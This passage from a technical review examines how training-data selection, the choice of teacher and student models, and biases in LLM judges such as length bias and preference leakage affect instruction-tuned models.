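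Niu and colleagues selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 data and trained Qwen3 8B on them. The model's average score was 63.9, compared with 60.2 for training on a random 50,000, 60.5 for the selection method from *#InsTag* and 60.4 for the full dataset. Most of the advantage over the random sample came from tests scored by an LLM judge. On tests with definite answers, the average was 80.1, compared with 78.2 for the random sample. Selecting examples with the specific tags but without the tree still gave an average of 63.5, so most of the benefit came from better labels.

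The tree can also be used to select examples that match a target. Niu and colleagues mapped the questions from three tests onto it and penalised any selection whose mix of topics differed from that of the tests. With 10,000 examples, this raised the score on ARC from 91.2 to 93.9 and on GSM8K from 85.7 to 89.7. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, the increase from 30.3 to 31.8 is only three more correct answers. The same technique would work with a log of users' requests as the target, which would be more useful to most developers than a better test score.

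Mirza and colleagues use simpler categories but measure quality differently in each. A small classifier sorts examples into mathematics, coding, generation, reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and extraction. A specialised model grades every step of a mathematical solution, and the solution receives the lowest of these grades because one wrong step ruins it. For code, another model judges whether the program works and writes an improved version, and the score is higher when fewer changes are needed. For writing tasks, the score depends on how many of the user's constraints the answer obeys. Using separate measures should reduce the bias that a single grader can have against complex tasks.

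A separate model, trained on the results of 18 models on 20,000 tasks, estimates the difficulty of each example. The method multiplies each example's difficulty by its quality to score it, and sets a quota for each category. Within a category, it makes as many clusters as the quota requires examples and takes the best example from each. If a cluster's best example is poor, the method skips that cluster and takes a high-scoring example from elsewhere in the category.

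Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and trained five base models. On average over 13 benchmarks, their selection beat a random sample, the longest answers, Deita's selection and the whole pool. With Mistral 7B, 50,000 examples were enough to beat the whole pool.

They then made the pool deliberately lopsided. It contained 366,000 examples, 96% from two categories and 4% from the other five. Their method selected a balanced 25,000 from it, while Deita's selection was even more lopsided than the pool. But the balanced data did not produce a better student, and random sampling did slightly better, though not significantly. Mirza and colleagues caution that they tried only one kind of imbalance. The quotas may also have forced the method to accept weak examples, because five of the categories had so few to choose from. New examples from a teacher might have helped,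 but the experiment tested only selection.

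## The case that teacher and student set the limits

Some researchers think that filtering out bad examples and planning for missing ones both matter less than the choice of teacher and student models. In their view, the base model determines most of what the student can know and work out, because pre-training uses far more text than any instruction dataset contains. How much fine-tuning helps depends on how well the teacher's answers suit the student, and the strongest teacher doesn't always write the most suitable answers. This view implies that a developer with disappointing results should try another base model or teacher before cleaning the data again.

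The argument starts from the same premise as LIMA, that knowledge comes from pre-training. But LIMA's examples were meant to be excellent for any student. If an example's suitability to the student matters, an excellent example for one student may teach another very little.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned students on ChatGPT's output to see how closely the students could match it. The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The data came from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a collection comparing ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The researchers varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

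The dataset was varied by the usual measures. Measured by BLEU, which scores shared wording, the average similarity between each request and the one most like it was 8%, compared with 61% in a set of similar size from Super-NaturalInstructions.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The ratings soon stopped improving with more data but kept improving with larger base models.

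Gudibande and colleagues found that the students had gained almost nothing on the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, the last of which is a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. Scores stayed flat or fell with more ChatGPT data, but rose steadily with a larger base model. The raters had evidently given credit for a confident, well-organised style. They also saw no programming requests, which the researchers had removed as too hard for crowd workers to check.

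Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by scale. ChatGPT learned from an enormous amount of text, and imitation data is perhaps a thousandth the size of a pre-training set. They add that training on correct answers can do harm. If a student doesn't know when the Los Angeles Dodgers last won the World Series, training it to reproduce the right year mostly teaches it to state a year confidently. If they are right, a filter that checks only whether answers are true would keep the examples that teach the student to guess.

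### What 6,000 targeted questions did

The researchers also built a small dataset for Natural Questions alone. They took ten question-answer pairs from its validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it write 6,000 more in the same style. These are the students' scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Student | No fine-tuning | Broad data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
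| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The targeted data had less than a tenth as many examples as the broad data, but it closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. The broad data made both students worse.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a student can imitate ChatGPT on one task, but that imitating it on everything would take a huge and far more diverse dataset. This is an argument for broad coverage, and the amount of data required looks more manageable now than it did in 2023. Covering GLAN's 126 disciplines with 6,000 examples each would take about 756,000 examples, roughly half the size of UltraChat.

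The student probably didn't learn many new facts, though, because six thousand generated questions can't have included the answers to more than a fraction of the test. It did learn from them to answer in a few words, which matters because the test counts only answers that match the reference. The student trained on the broad data learned to chat instead, which probably explains why it scored below the untrained model. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks. As with the German legal questions, the broad data probably lacked a kind of task more than a set of facts.

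The table also shows that the base model alone doesn't determine the score. The 7-billion-parameter student with targeted data outscored the 13-billion-parameter one with broad data or none.

### Orca and the distillation of reasoning

Microsoft's Orca (2023) was an early response to this pessimism. Microsoft trained the student on far more examples, which included a stronger model's explanations as well as its answers.

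An explanation gives the student a procedure to practise. Suppose a train leaves at 2:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The bare answer, 4:15, is only a few tokens long. A worked answer adds an hour to reach 3:40, then 35 minutes to reach 4:15, and the training loss includes every token of those steps. The student can reuse the procedure on other journeys, whereas learning the capital of Tanzania doesn't help with the capital of Peru. Orca's approach therefore addresses the pessimism about problem solving better than the pessimism about facts. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for something like it when they acknowledged using only simple methods of collecting data.

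Distillation means training a model on a teacher model's output. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), training small models on the long reasoning of strong ones such as DeepSeek-R1 has become the main way to teach them to reason.

Distillation also works for longer jobs. *WorkFactory* (Dai, 2026) describes 112,686 professional tasks across 612 occupations. A planner first works out what information each task requires and where the model will find it. A trial run then exposes anything missing, so that the teacher doesn't fail for lack of a document. Fine-tuning on the teacher's recorded work improved three Qwen students on four benchmarks of professional work. The largest student, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 879 to 1565 on a benchmark that uses Elo ratings. By the usual Elo formula, the fine-tuned model would win about 98% of comparisons with the original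 model.

The original claim that imitation can't improve problem solving was therefore too strong. The claim about facts has held up better, because training on GLAN's 10 million questions greatly improved Mistral's mathematics but barely changed its MMLU score. *WorkFactory* also fits the 2023 finding that students improve at what their training data contains, because its training tasks are the same kind of work as its tests.

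### When a larger teacher does worse

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the best model available is the best teacher. They had 19 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, answer the same 100,000 Magpie instructions. They then trained five base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. In a smaller comparison, GPT-4 served as a twentieth teacher and answered a different mixture of 100,000 instructions.

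Xu and colleagues found that the smaller of two models was generally the better teacher in three model families: Gemma 2 (9B over 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B over 32B) and Llama 3.1 (70B over 405B). They call this the Larger Models' Paradox and compare the larger model's answers to a university textbook in a primary school. They scored the students on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, both of which use an LLM judge.

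The individual results are less consistent. On the average of the two benchmarks, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma teacher led by 0.7 to 1.7 points with four of the five students and lost with the fifth. The 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher also led with four students, but by no more than 0.7 points. When the researchers repeated one training run with different samples of the instructions, the average had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so chance could account for most of the Llama differences.

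The largest Qwen2.5 teacher, with 72 billion parameters, doesn't fit the paradox, because it was the best of its family for four of the five students. In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B as the student averaged 21.6, 21.1, 20.1 and 31.0 with Qwen2.5 teachers of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. If the largest teacher had simply been too advanced for the student, it should have produced the lowest score.

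Students also tended to do well with teachers from their own family. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma base model did best with answers from the finished Gemma chat model of the same size. This has little practical use, since a developer who has the chat model doesn't need to train another, but it suggests that familiar answers are easier to learn from.

GPT-4 did worst of the teachers compared. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 16.2 when trained on Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues think the student learned from GPT-4 to give short answers, which the judge scored lower. If so, the low average reflects the test more than GPT-4's quality as a teacher.

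### Predicting which teacher will work

Training a student on every candidate teacher's answers is expensive, so Xu and colleagues looked for a score that would predict the result. Their Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR) is

$$\mathrm{CAR}=\frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, $L$ is the student's average loss on those answers before training, and $\beta$, set to 3, controls how much the loss counts. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8. The first teacher scores 10/4, or 2.50, and the second scores 9/3.4, or about 2.65. The second ranks higher because the student has a lower loss on its answers, even though their reward is also lower.

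For each student, the researchers ranked the teachers by CAR and compared that ranking with the order of the student's actual scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.889. Ranking by the student's IFD scores gave 0.837, by answer length 0.590, and by the student's perplexity 0.432.

But the reward model alone gave 0.871, so adjusting for compatibility added less than 0.02. Most of that gain came from one student, Qwen2.5 3B, where the correlation rose from 0.746 to 0.811. With a weaker reward model, the adjustment lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.804 to 0.798. The experiment shows that reward models predict good teachers fairly well, but it offers little evidence that compatibility, at least as CAR measures it, explains the rest.

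Xu and colleagues didn't test mathematics or complex reasoning. Most of the later experiments did, and many of their benchmarks have definite answers, so style matters less.

### Does the paradox hold for reasoning?

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) found that students with up to 3 billion parameters didn't consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. Mixing long and short solutions, or solutions from large and small teachers, worked better than using either kind alone. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) suggests that this may be because developers train strong reasoning models to reach right answers, not to write steps that a small model can easily follow.

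Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran this experiment and added the student before distillation as a missing baseline. In most cases, training on either teacher's solutions had made the student worse at mathematics. The students were already finished chat models with good reasoning, and the original experiment had mainly measured which teacher's solutions harmed their performance less.

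The earlier study had also used only the problems that both teachers solved. This isolates reasoning style but removes a strong teacher's main advantage, that it solves more problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues used all of each teacher's correct solutions and chose 15 BBH tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students.

Distillation reliably helped on 11 of these when the teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters. On eight of them, the smaller teacher was better for the smallest students, as the paradox predicts. When the teachers differed in how long they reasoned, only two of ten tasks showed this pattern. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did better or about as well. In a separate test, Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from providing more correct examples.

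Eight out of 11 supports the paradox more strongly than their cautious conclusion suggests. But most of the results come from single runs on small tests, and they found no clear sign of the pattern when they repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds.

A larger comparison points the other way. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve 5,000 maths problems and trained five base models on each set of solutions, repeating everything three times. These are average scores, in percent, on four maths benchmarks for six of the teachers and four of the students:

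| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Magistral Small (24B) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 30.6 |

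Every student did better with the 4-billion-parameter teacher than with the 235-billion-parameter one from the same family. Magistral Small was also a better teacher than GPT-OSS 120B for every student, although it scored 17 points lower on the tests. These gaps are too large and too consistent to be noise.

The table is also the clearest evidence that the base model matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are about the same size, but when trained on QwQ's solutions, Llama scored 27.1 and Qwen scored 52.0. Even with the best of the 11 teachers, the Llama student scored well below the 35.2 that the Qwen student reached with the worst.

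It is less clear how much the right teacher depends on the student. DeepSeek-R1 was the third-best teacher for Qwen3 14B but the seventh-best for Qwen2.5 7B. However, GPT-OSS was a poor teacher for all five students, including the Llama model. Some teachers' solutions may be hard for any small model to learn from.

### Unfamiliar, but not too unfamiliar

CAR treats a low loss as good. Yang and colleagues found that a low loss isn't enough, because a student learns little from solutions to which it already assigns a high probability. For Qwen2.5 7B, solutions from Magistral Small had the lowest average surprisal (the negative log-probability of each token) but gave only middling results. Solutions from GPT-OSS 20B had the highest and gave poor results. The best results came from solutions with surprisal between these two.

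They therefore propose the rank-surprisal ratio,

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\text{average rank of the tokens}}{\text{average surprisal of the tokens}}$$

A token has rank 1 if it is the student's most likely next token, rank 2 if it is the second most likely, and so on. Suppose a student gives "therefore" a probability of 0.6, ranking it first, and "hence" 0.1, ranking it third. "Therefore" has a ratio of 1/0.51, or about 2.0, and "hence" has 3/2.30, or about 1.3. A token ranked 50th with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of 50/6.9, or about 7.2. Lower ratios are better, so "hence" scores best of the three. The student wouldn't normally choose it but still ranks it near the top.

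Across the 11 teachers, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' later scores. Yang and colleagues also used it to pick the best solution to each problem and to choose a teacher based on a small sample of each teacher's work. In both uses, it beat earlier methods for all five students. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a score that combines the variety of a teacher's data with its fit to the student. Students whose teacher was chosen by that score did 7% better on GSM8K and 2% better on MATH, a set of competition problems, than students taught by the best-performing teacher.

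Whether a stronger teacher helps may also depend on the stage of training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that strengthening the teacher can make students worse when distillation happens during pre-training. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from Mistral, describes the same effect in pre-training, where Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. But in post-training, the stage that uses instruction data, the students benefited from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1.

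### Taking the teacher's knowledge out of its answers

If students can't absorb a teacher's knowledge through fine-tuning, the knowledge in its answers may just get in the way. Ichinose and colleagues drew this conclusion from the ChatGPT experiment and tried to remove it. Their method, CoDIT, uses contrastive decoding, which picks each token by comparing two models. Here the two are the finished teacher and the base model it came from. For a candidate token $v$, the score is

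$$s(v)=\log P_{\text{post}}(v)-\log P_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

$P_{\text{post}}$ and $P_{\text{pre}}$ are the probabilities that the finished model and its base model assign to the next token, given the request and the answer so far. Suppose an answer could begin with "The" or "Leaves". The finished model gives "The" a probability of 0.50 and the base model gives it 0.40, while "Leaves" gets 0.30 from the finished model and 0.03 from the base model. "The" scores 0.22 and "Leaves" scores 2.30, so the method picks "Leaves". Only the finished model gives "Leaves" a substantial probability, so the preference for it must come from post-training.

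This rule alone would produce nonsense. A token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 scores 4.6 and would beat both. So the method considers only tokens whose probability in the finished model is at least some fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off in this example is 0.05.

Ichinose and colleagues used CoDIT to generate answers to 250,333 real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M with three teachers, then trained three students on each teacher's answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, all nine students won more often than students trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers. They also did better on WildBench, a test built from real conversations, by up to 6.0 points. When the researchers also included a method that picks the best of five ordinary answers, CoDIT came first on MT-Bench for only four of the nine students.

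A grader rated the two kinds of answer about equally good, so quality doesn't seem to explain the gains. Training on the CoDIT answers also changed the student's parameters in a direction closer to that of the teacher's own post-training. But neither result shows that removing knowledge helps, and all three benchmarks rely on LLM judges. The method also requires the teacher's base model, which the developers of closed models don't release.

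In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.7 on WildBench when trained on WildChat's older answers and 54.1 when trained on CoDIT answers from Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3 8B scored 30.0 and 62.2 on the same two datasets. Switching the student from Llama to Qwen3 added about 8 points, while switching datasets added about 32. In the maths experiment, a better base model could outweigh any choice of teacher, but the source of the answers mattered more in ordinary conversation, as scored by an LLM judge.

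### Fitting the tasks to the student

The teacher can also adjust the questions. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system in which software agents test each question on two models before accepting it. One agent writes a question from a document, along with a scoring guide. A weak solver, which is the future student, and a strong solver both attempt the question, and a judge marks their attempts. If the result is unsatisfactory, the main agent sends the reason to the agent that wrote the question, which then tries a different angle.

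When the source is computer science papers, the system accepts a question only if the strong solver averages at least 65%, the weak solver scores below 50%, and the gap between them is at least 20 points. The weak solver was Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, and the strong solver was the version with 397 billion. Kimi K2.6, a large model from 2026, wrote the questions.

The writer's first questions were too easy. On questions written from an ordinary prompt, the weak solver averaged 67.7% and the strong one 69.6%, so the questions barely distinguished a small model from one a hundred times larger. The first question was usually a general one about what the paper says. After an average of 6.6 rounds, the questions covered specific steps in an algorithm or details of an experiment, and the weak solver averaged 45.8% and the strong one 77.2%. Modern teacher models evidently still default to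 easy questions, at least with this kind of material.

Legal documents caused the opposite problem. Kimi's first questions were so hard that the weak solver averaged 15.9% and often scored zero on at least four of its five attempts. The system made the questions easier, which raised the average to 28.3%.

Kulikov and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of ordinary and adjusted questions from each source:

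| Test | Before training | Ordinary questions | Adjusted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, ordinary questions | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Computer science, adjusted questions | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| PRBench-Legal | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |

On PRBench-Legal, an outside test of legal reasoning, the untrained 397-billion-parameter model scored 40.4, less than the small model after training on adjusted questions. Training on adjusted mathematical and scientific problems raised the small model's score on an outside benchmark by only 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 for ordinary problems. The small model was already good at such problems, and about half of the improvement came from shorter reasoning, which ran out of space less often.

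These students were trained with reinforcement learning, which limits how far the results apply to instruction data. The student attempts each question several times and learns to favour the better attempts, so it learns nothing from a question if every attempt scores zero. In supervised fine-tuning, the student could still copy the teacher's answer, so very hard questions may do less harm. The adjusted legal questions were also shorter, which happened to make them more like the test.

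The procedure also reduces coverage. It produced 2,800 acceptable questions from more than 10,000 computer science papers, and a final check left 1,300 of them. A subject that rarely yields questions in the right range of difficulty would shrink or disappear, as it could with a filter.

Kulikov and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the agents' instructions over 233 rounds. This raised the share of questions that separated the two solvers from 62.1% to 79.6%. One new rule required the writer to reject any question that a solver could answer without reading the paper.

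Esakkiraja (2026), in *AutoSynthData*, describes work at ServiceNow, a business software company, on generating training data for the agents that businesses use.

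## Whether test scores measure ability or style

Much of the evidence for filtering comes from LLM judges, but the student models they prefer are not always more capable. The model trained on the AlpaGasus selection won its judged comparisons but lost points on MMLU. Crowd workers gave high ratings to models trained to imitate ChatGPT, although those models had gained almost nothing on benchmarks. A filter can produce this pattern by keeping examples in a style that judges like, so that the student learns the style and wins more comparisons without solving more problems.

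### How a judge compares two answers

In pairwise judging, a judge model reads two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval does this with 805 requests. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers. A judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

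Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so AlpacaEval randomises the order. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used a stricter rule. GPT-4 judges every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and a model wins only if GPT-4 prefers its answer both times. Swapping can't correct a bias towards features of the answer itself, such as a preference for longer answers.

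Dubois and colleagues measured that bias by adding one sentence to the prompt, asking the tested model to be either concise or as detailed as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent, before and after a correction for length:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: normal | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: normal | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
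| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo has the same knowledge in all three cases, yet its raw score nearly triples from the concise prompt to the detailed one. Some of the difference may be justified, since a concise answer can leave out useful information.

### Taking length out of the win rate

The correction starts with a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts:

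$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The general strengths of the tested model and the baseline are $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$. Their answers have lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ is how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the request, $\gamma_x$, which can affect the two models differently.

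After fitting the formula to the verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. If the other terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.8, the total is 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

The length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. It doesn't remove every effect of length, as Claude 2.1's results show, and it doesn't correct for other style biases, such as a judge's bias toward lists. It can also remove credit that a long answer earned by being more complete.

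Correcting for response length can change whether a filtered dataset appears to beat the full one. Han and Huang trained Llama 3.1 8B on the full WizardLM dataset and on five different 10% subsets of it. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini preferred the model trained on each subset to the one trained on the full dataset. On AlpacaEval, the full dataset had a raw win rate of 6.0%, compared with 6.3% for the subset chosen by IFD and 6.1% for the one chosen by their own method. With length controlled, the full dataset scored 14.8%, those two subsets scored 12.8% and 13.1%, and the other three scored lower still. On the Alpaca instructions with GPT-4's answers, however, the same two methods stayed ahead of the full dataset after the correction (14.9% and 14.4% against 13.2%). Style therefore explains some of the wins from filtering, but probably not all of them.

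### When the judge is related to the teacher

A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. Dubois and colleagues found that this effect was smaller than most differences between models. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves, and all three judges ranked five models in the same order. But those five models differed a lot in ability, whereas two student models trained on subsets of the same dataset may be nearly equal.

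*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge also favours students trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B base models on each set of answers, then had the three teacher models judge the students against one another.

With Mistral as the student, GPT-4o judged that its own student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%, and its own 63.2%. Each judge thus declared its own student the winner. The researchers summarise such disagreements with a preference leakage score,

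$$\mathrm{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where $W_{ii}$ is the win rate that judge $i$ gives its own student, and $A_i$ is that student's average win rate from the two judges. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, so its own teacher's verdict is 19.9% above the average. For Gemini's student, the figure is 16.9%. The score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. These are the scores averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard:

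| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large in two of the pairings and absent in the third, so it depends heavily on the models involved. It also weakens when the judge is less closely related to the students' teacher model. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the bias score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%, and with judges from older series it was 2.8%.

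The judges could not reliably identify their own students, but a small classifier picked the correct teacher out of three 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers still showed their teachers' habits. Li and colleagues also had a separate model rewrite the answers to remove style while keeping the content. This reduced the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting instead reduced it to 9.8%. About half of the bias therefore came from surface features of the text. The bias was smallest on mathematical questions, where judging is less subjective.

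In filtering experiments, a judge's preference for the teacher model should largely cancel out, because the filtered subset and the random sample come from the same pool and have the same teacher. A preference shared by the filter and the judge would still affect the comparison. In AlpaGasus, ChatGPT graded the examples and GPT-4 judged the students. Deita's scorers learned from ChatGPT, and GPT-4 graded the results. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 favor similar answers, the filter keeps the kind of answers that the judge later scores highly. Li and colleagues didn't test filters, so their scores don't show how large this effect is.

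### Choosing the longest answers

If judges like long answers, selecting training examples only by length should produce a model they rate highly. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, without checking whether the answers were right. It compared this selection with the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had graded highest, LIMA's 1,000 examples, and all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

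On five test sets with 1,030 requests in total, GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 7B trained on the longest answers to the same model trained on any of the others. Against LIMA, it won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. PaLM 2, a judge from Google, agreed. The results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were less uniform. These are raw win rates, in percent:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
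| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| 1,000 with the highest grades | 2.69 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 6.76 | 5.64 |
| 1,000 with the longest answers | 3.16 | 7.13 | 4.80 |

The graded examples also did slightly better than the longest ones when both came from the WizardLM data (4.32 against 4.09), and with Mistral on MT-Bench (6.06 against 5.80). Still, choosing the longest examples takes seconds, and it roughly matched or beat a filter that needs a language model to grade every example.

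ChatGPT had graded most of the longest answers only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have discarded them. Yet GPT-4 preferred the student model trained on them. This is some evidence that a ChatGPT filter and a GPT-4 judge don't share the same preferences, at least about length.

Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out the judge's length bias. They stopped the rival students from ending an answer before 150 tokens, and the student trained on long answers still won. This check is weak because forcing a model to continue after it has finished mostly produces padding. With Mistral, they used prompts to get answers of similar length from each student, which is fairer, and the student trained on long answers won again. They also collected 425 human preferences, telling people to ignore length, and that student won 71.0% of comparisons against the one trained on all of Alpaca.

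They then had ChatGPT criticise and rewrite the 1,000 long answers, which raised the Llama 2 7B win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%. The student's answers became slightly shorter, so length clearly doesn't explain the improvement. But the rewriting prompt suggested changes such as adding bullet points, so the improvement could still be one of style.

Tests without a judge give a better idea of what the student gained. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training on either the longest or the highest-graded answers raised Llama 2 7B's average on standard benchmarks by about one point. Shen tested the same idea independently, with identical training settings for every dataset, and got a larger difference. Before training, Llama 2 7B averaged 47.4 on seven benchmarks. It averaged 46.2 after training on all of Alpaca, 47.9 with a random subset, 48.1 with the highest-graded examples and 49.9 with the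 longest. Training on the longest answers left the MMLU score unchanged at 45.7, so the gain came from other benchmarks, including a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which the other subsets had made the model worse.

Style alone doesn't explain this, but it was still behind many of the judged wins. Shen read 50 comparisons in which the student trained on long answers beat the one trained on everything. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 preferred the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In four others, GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed.

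Selecting examples by length also changes which tasks the student model is trained on. Among the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples, 70% of the instructions began with a request to write, generate, create or compose something. Editing and classification tasks, which need short answers, nearly disappeared.

### Long answers or short prompts?

*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) compared the combined length of the prompt and answer with three other simple measures. Response ratio was the number of tokens in the answer divided by the number in the prompt. Alignment was the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and answer. Semantic density was higher when the answer used rarer words.

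For each measure, they sorted the examples by score and split them into three bins with about the same number of tokens. If they had used equal numbers of examples, the bin with the longest texts would have given its student far more training. They trained a separate student on each bin, using two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for a total of 48 runs across the four measures. They measured each student's perplexity on held-out examples, where lower is better, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade 100 of its answers from 1 to 10.

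The response ratio was the most consistent predictor of low perplexity. The grades were much less informative, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals, though the bin with the highest ratios tended to be near the top.

Selecting examples by alignment seemed to work on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle alignment bin did best. This may be because about 49% of the examples with high response ratios were in the top alignment bin on Natural Instructions, while about 49% were in the middle bin on FLAN. To separate the two measures, Necula and colleagues removed the examples with the highest response ratios and sorted the rest by alignment again. On FLAN with the Qwen model, the middle bin lost its advantage. When they instead removed the best-aligned examples and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results changed very little. These checks, which took another 24 runs, suggest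 that the apparent benefit of alignment came from the response ratio.

The result may simply reflect how many answer tokens the student trained on. In FLAN's top bin, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5. In the other two bins, the medians were 113.5 and 3. By these figures, answers made up about 36% of the tokens in the top bin and under 3% in the others. The student learns mainly from predicting answers, so with the same total budget it got perhaps ten times as much practice from the top bin. Necula and colleagues similarly credit "answer-dense supervision". A high response ratio may reflect how much training an example supplies per token more than how good the example is.

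Perplexity avoids a judge's biases, but it measures how well a student model predicts the answers in these datasets, including their format. The experiment also used one random seed, a 10% sample of the training data and only the early part of training. Natural Instructions and FLAN consist largely of traditional language tasks, many with answers such as "Yes" or "positive". In chat data from a strong teacher, most answers are longer than the requests, so the response ratio might distinguish good examples from bad ones much less well there.

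### Training settings that change the winner

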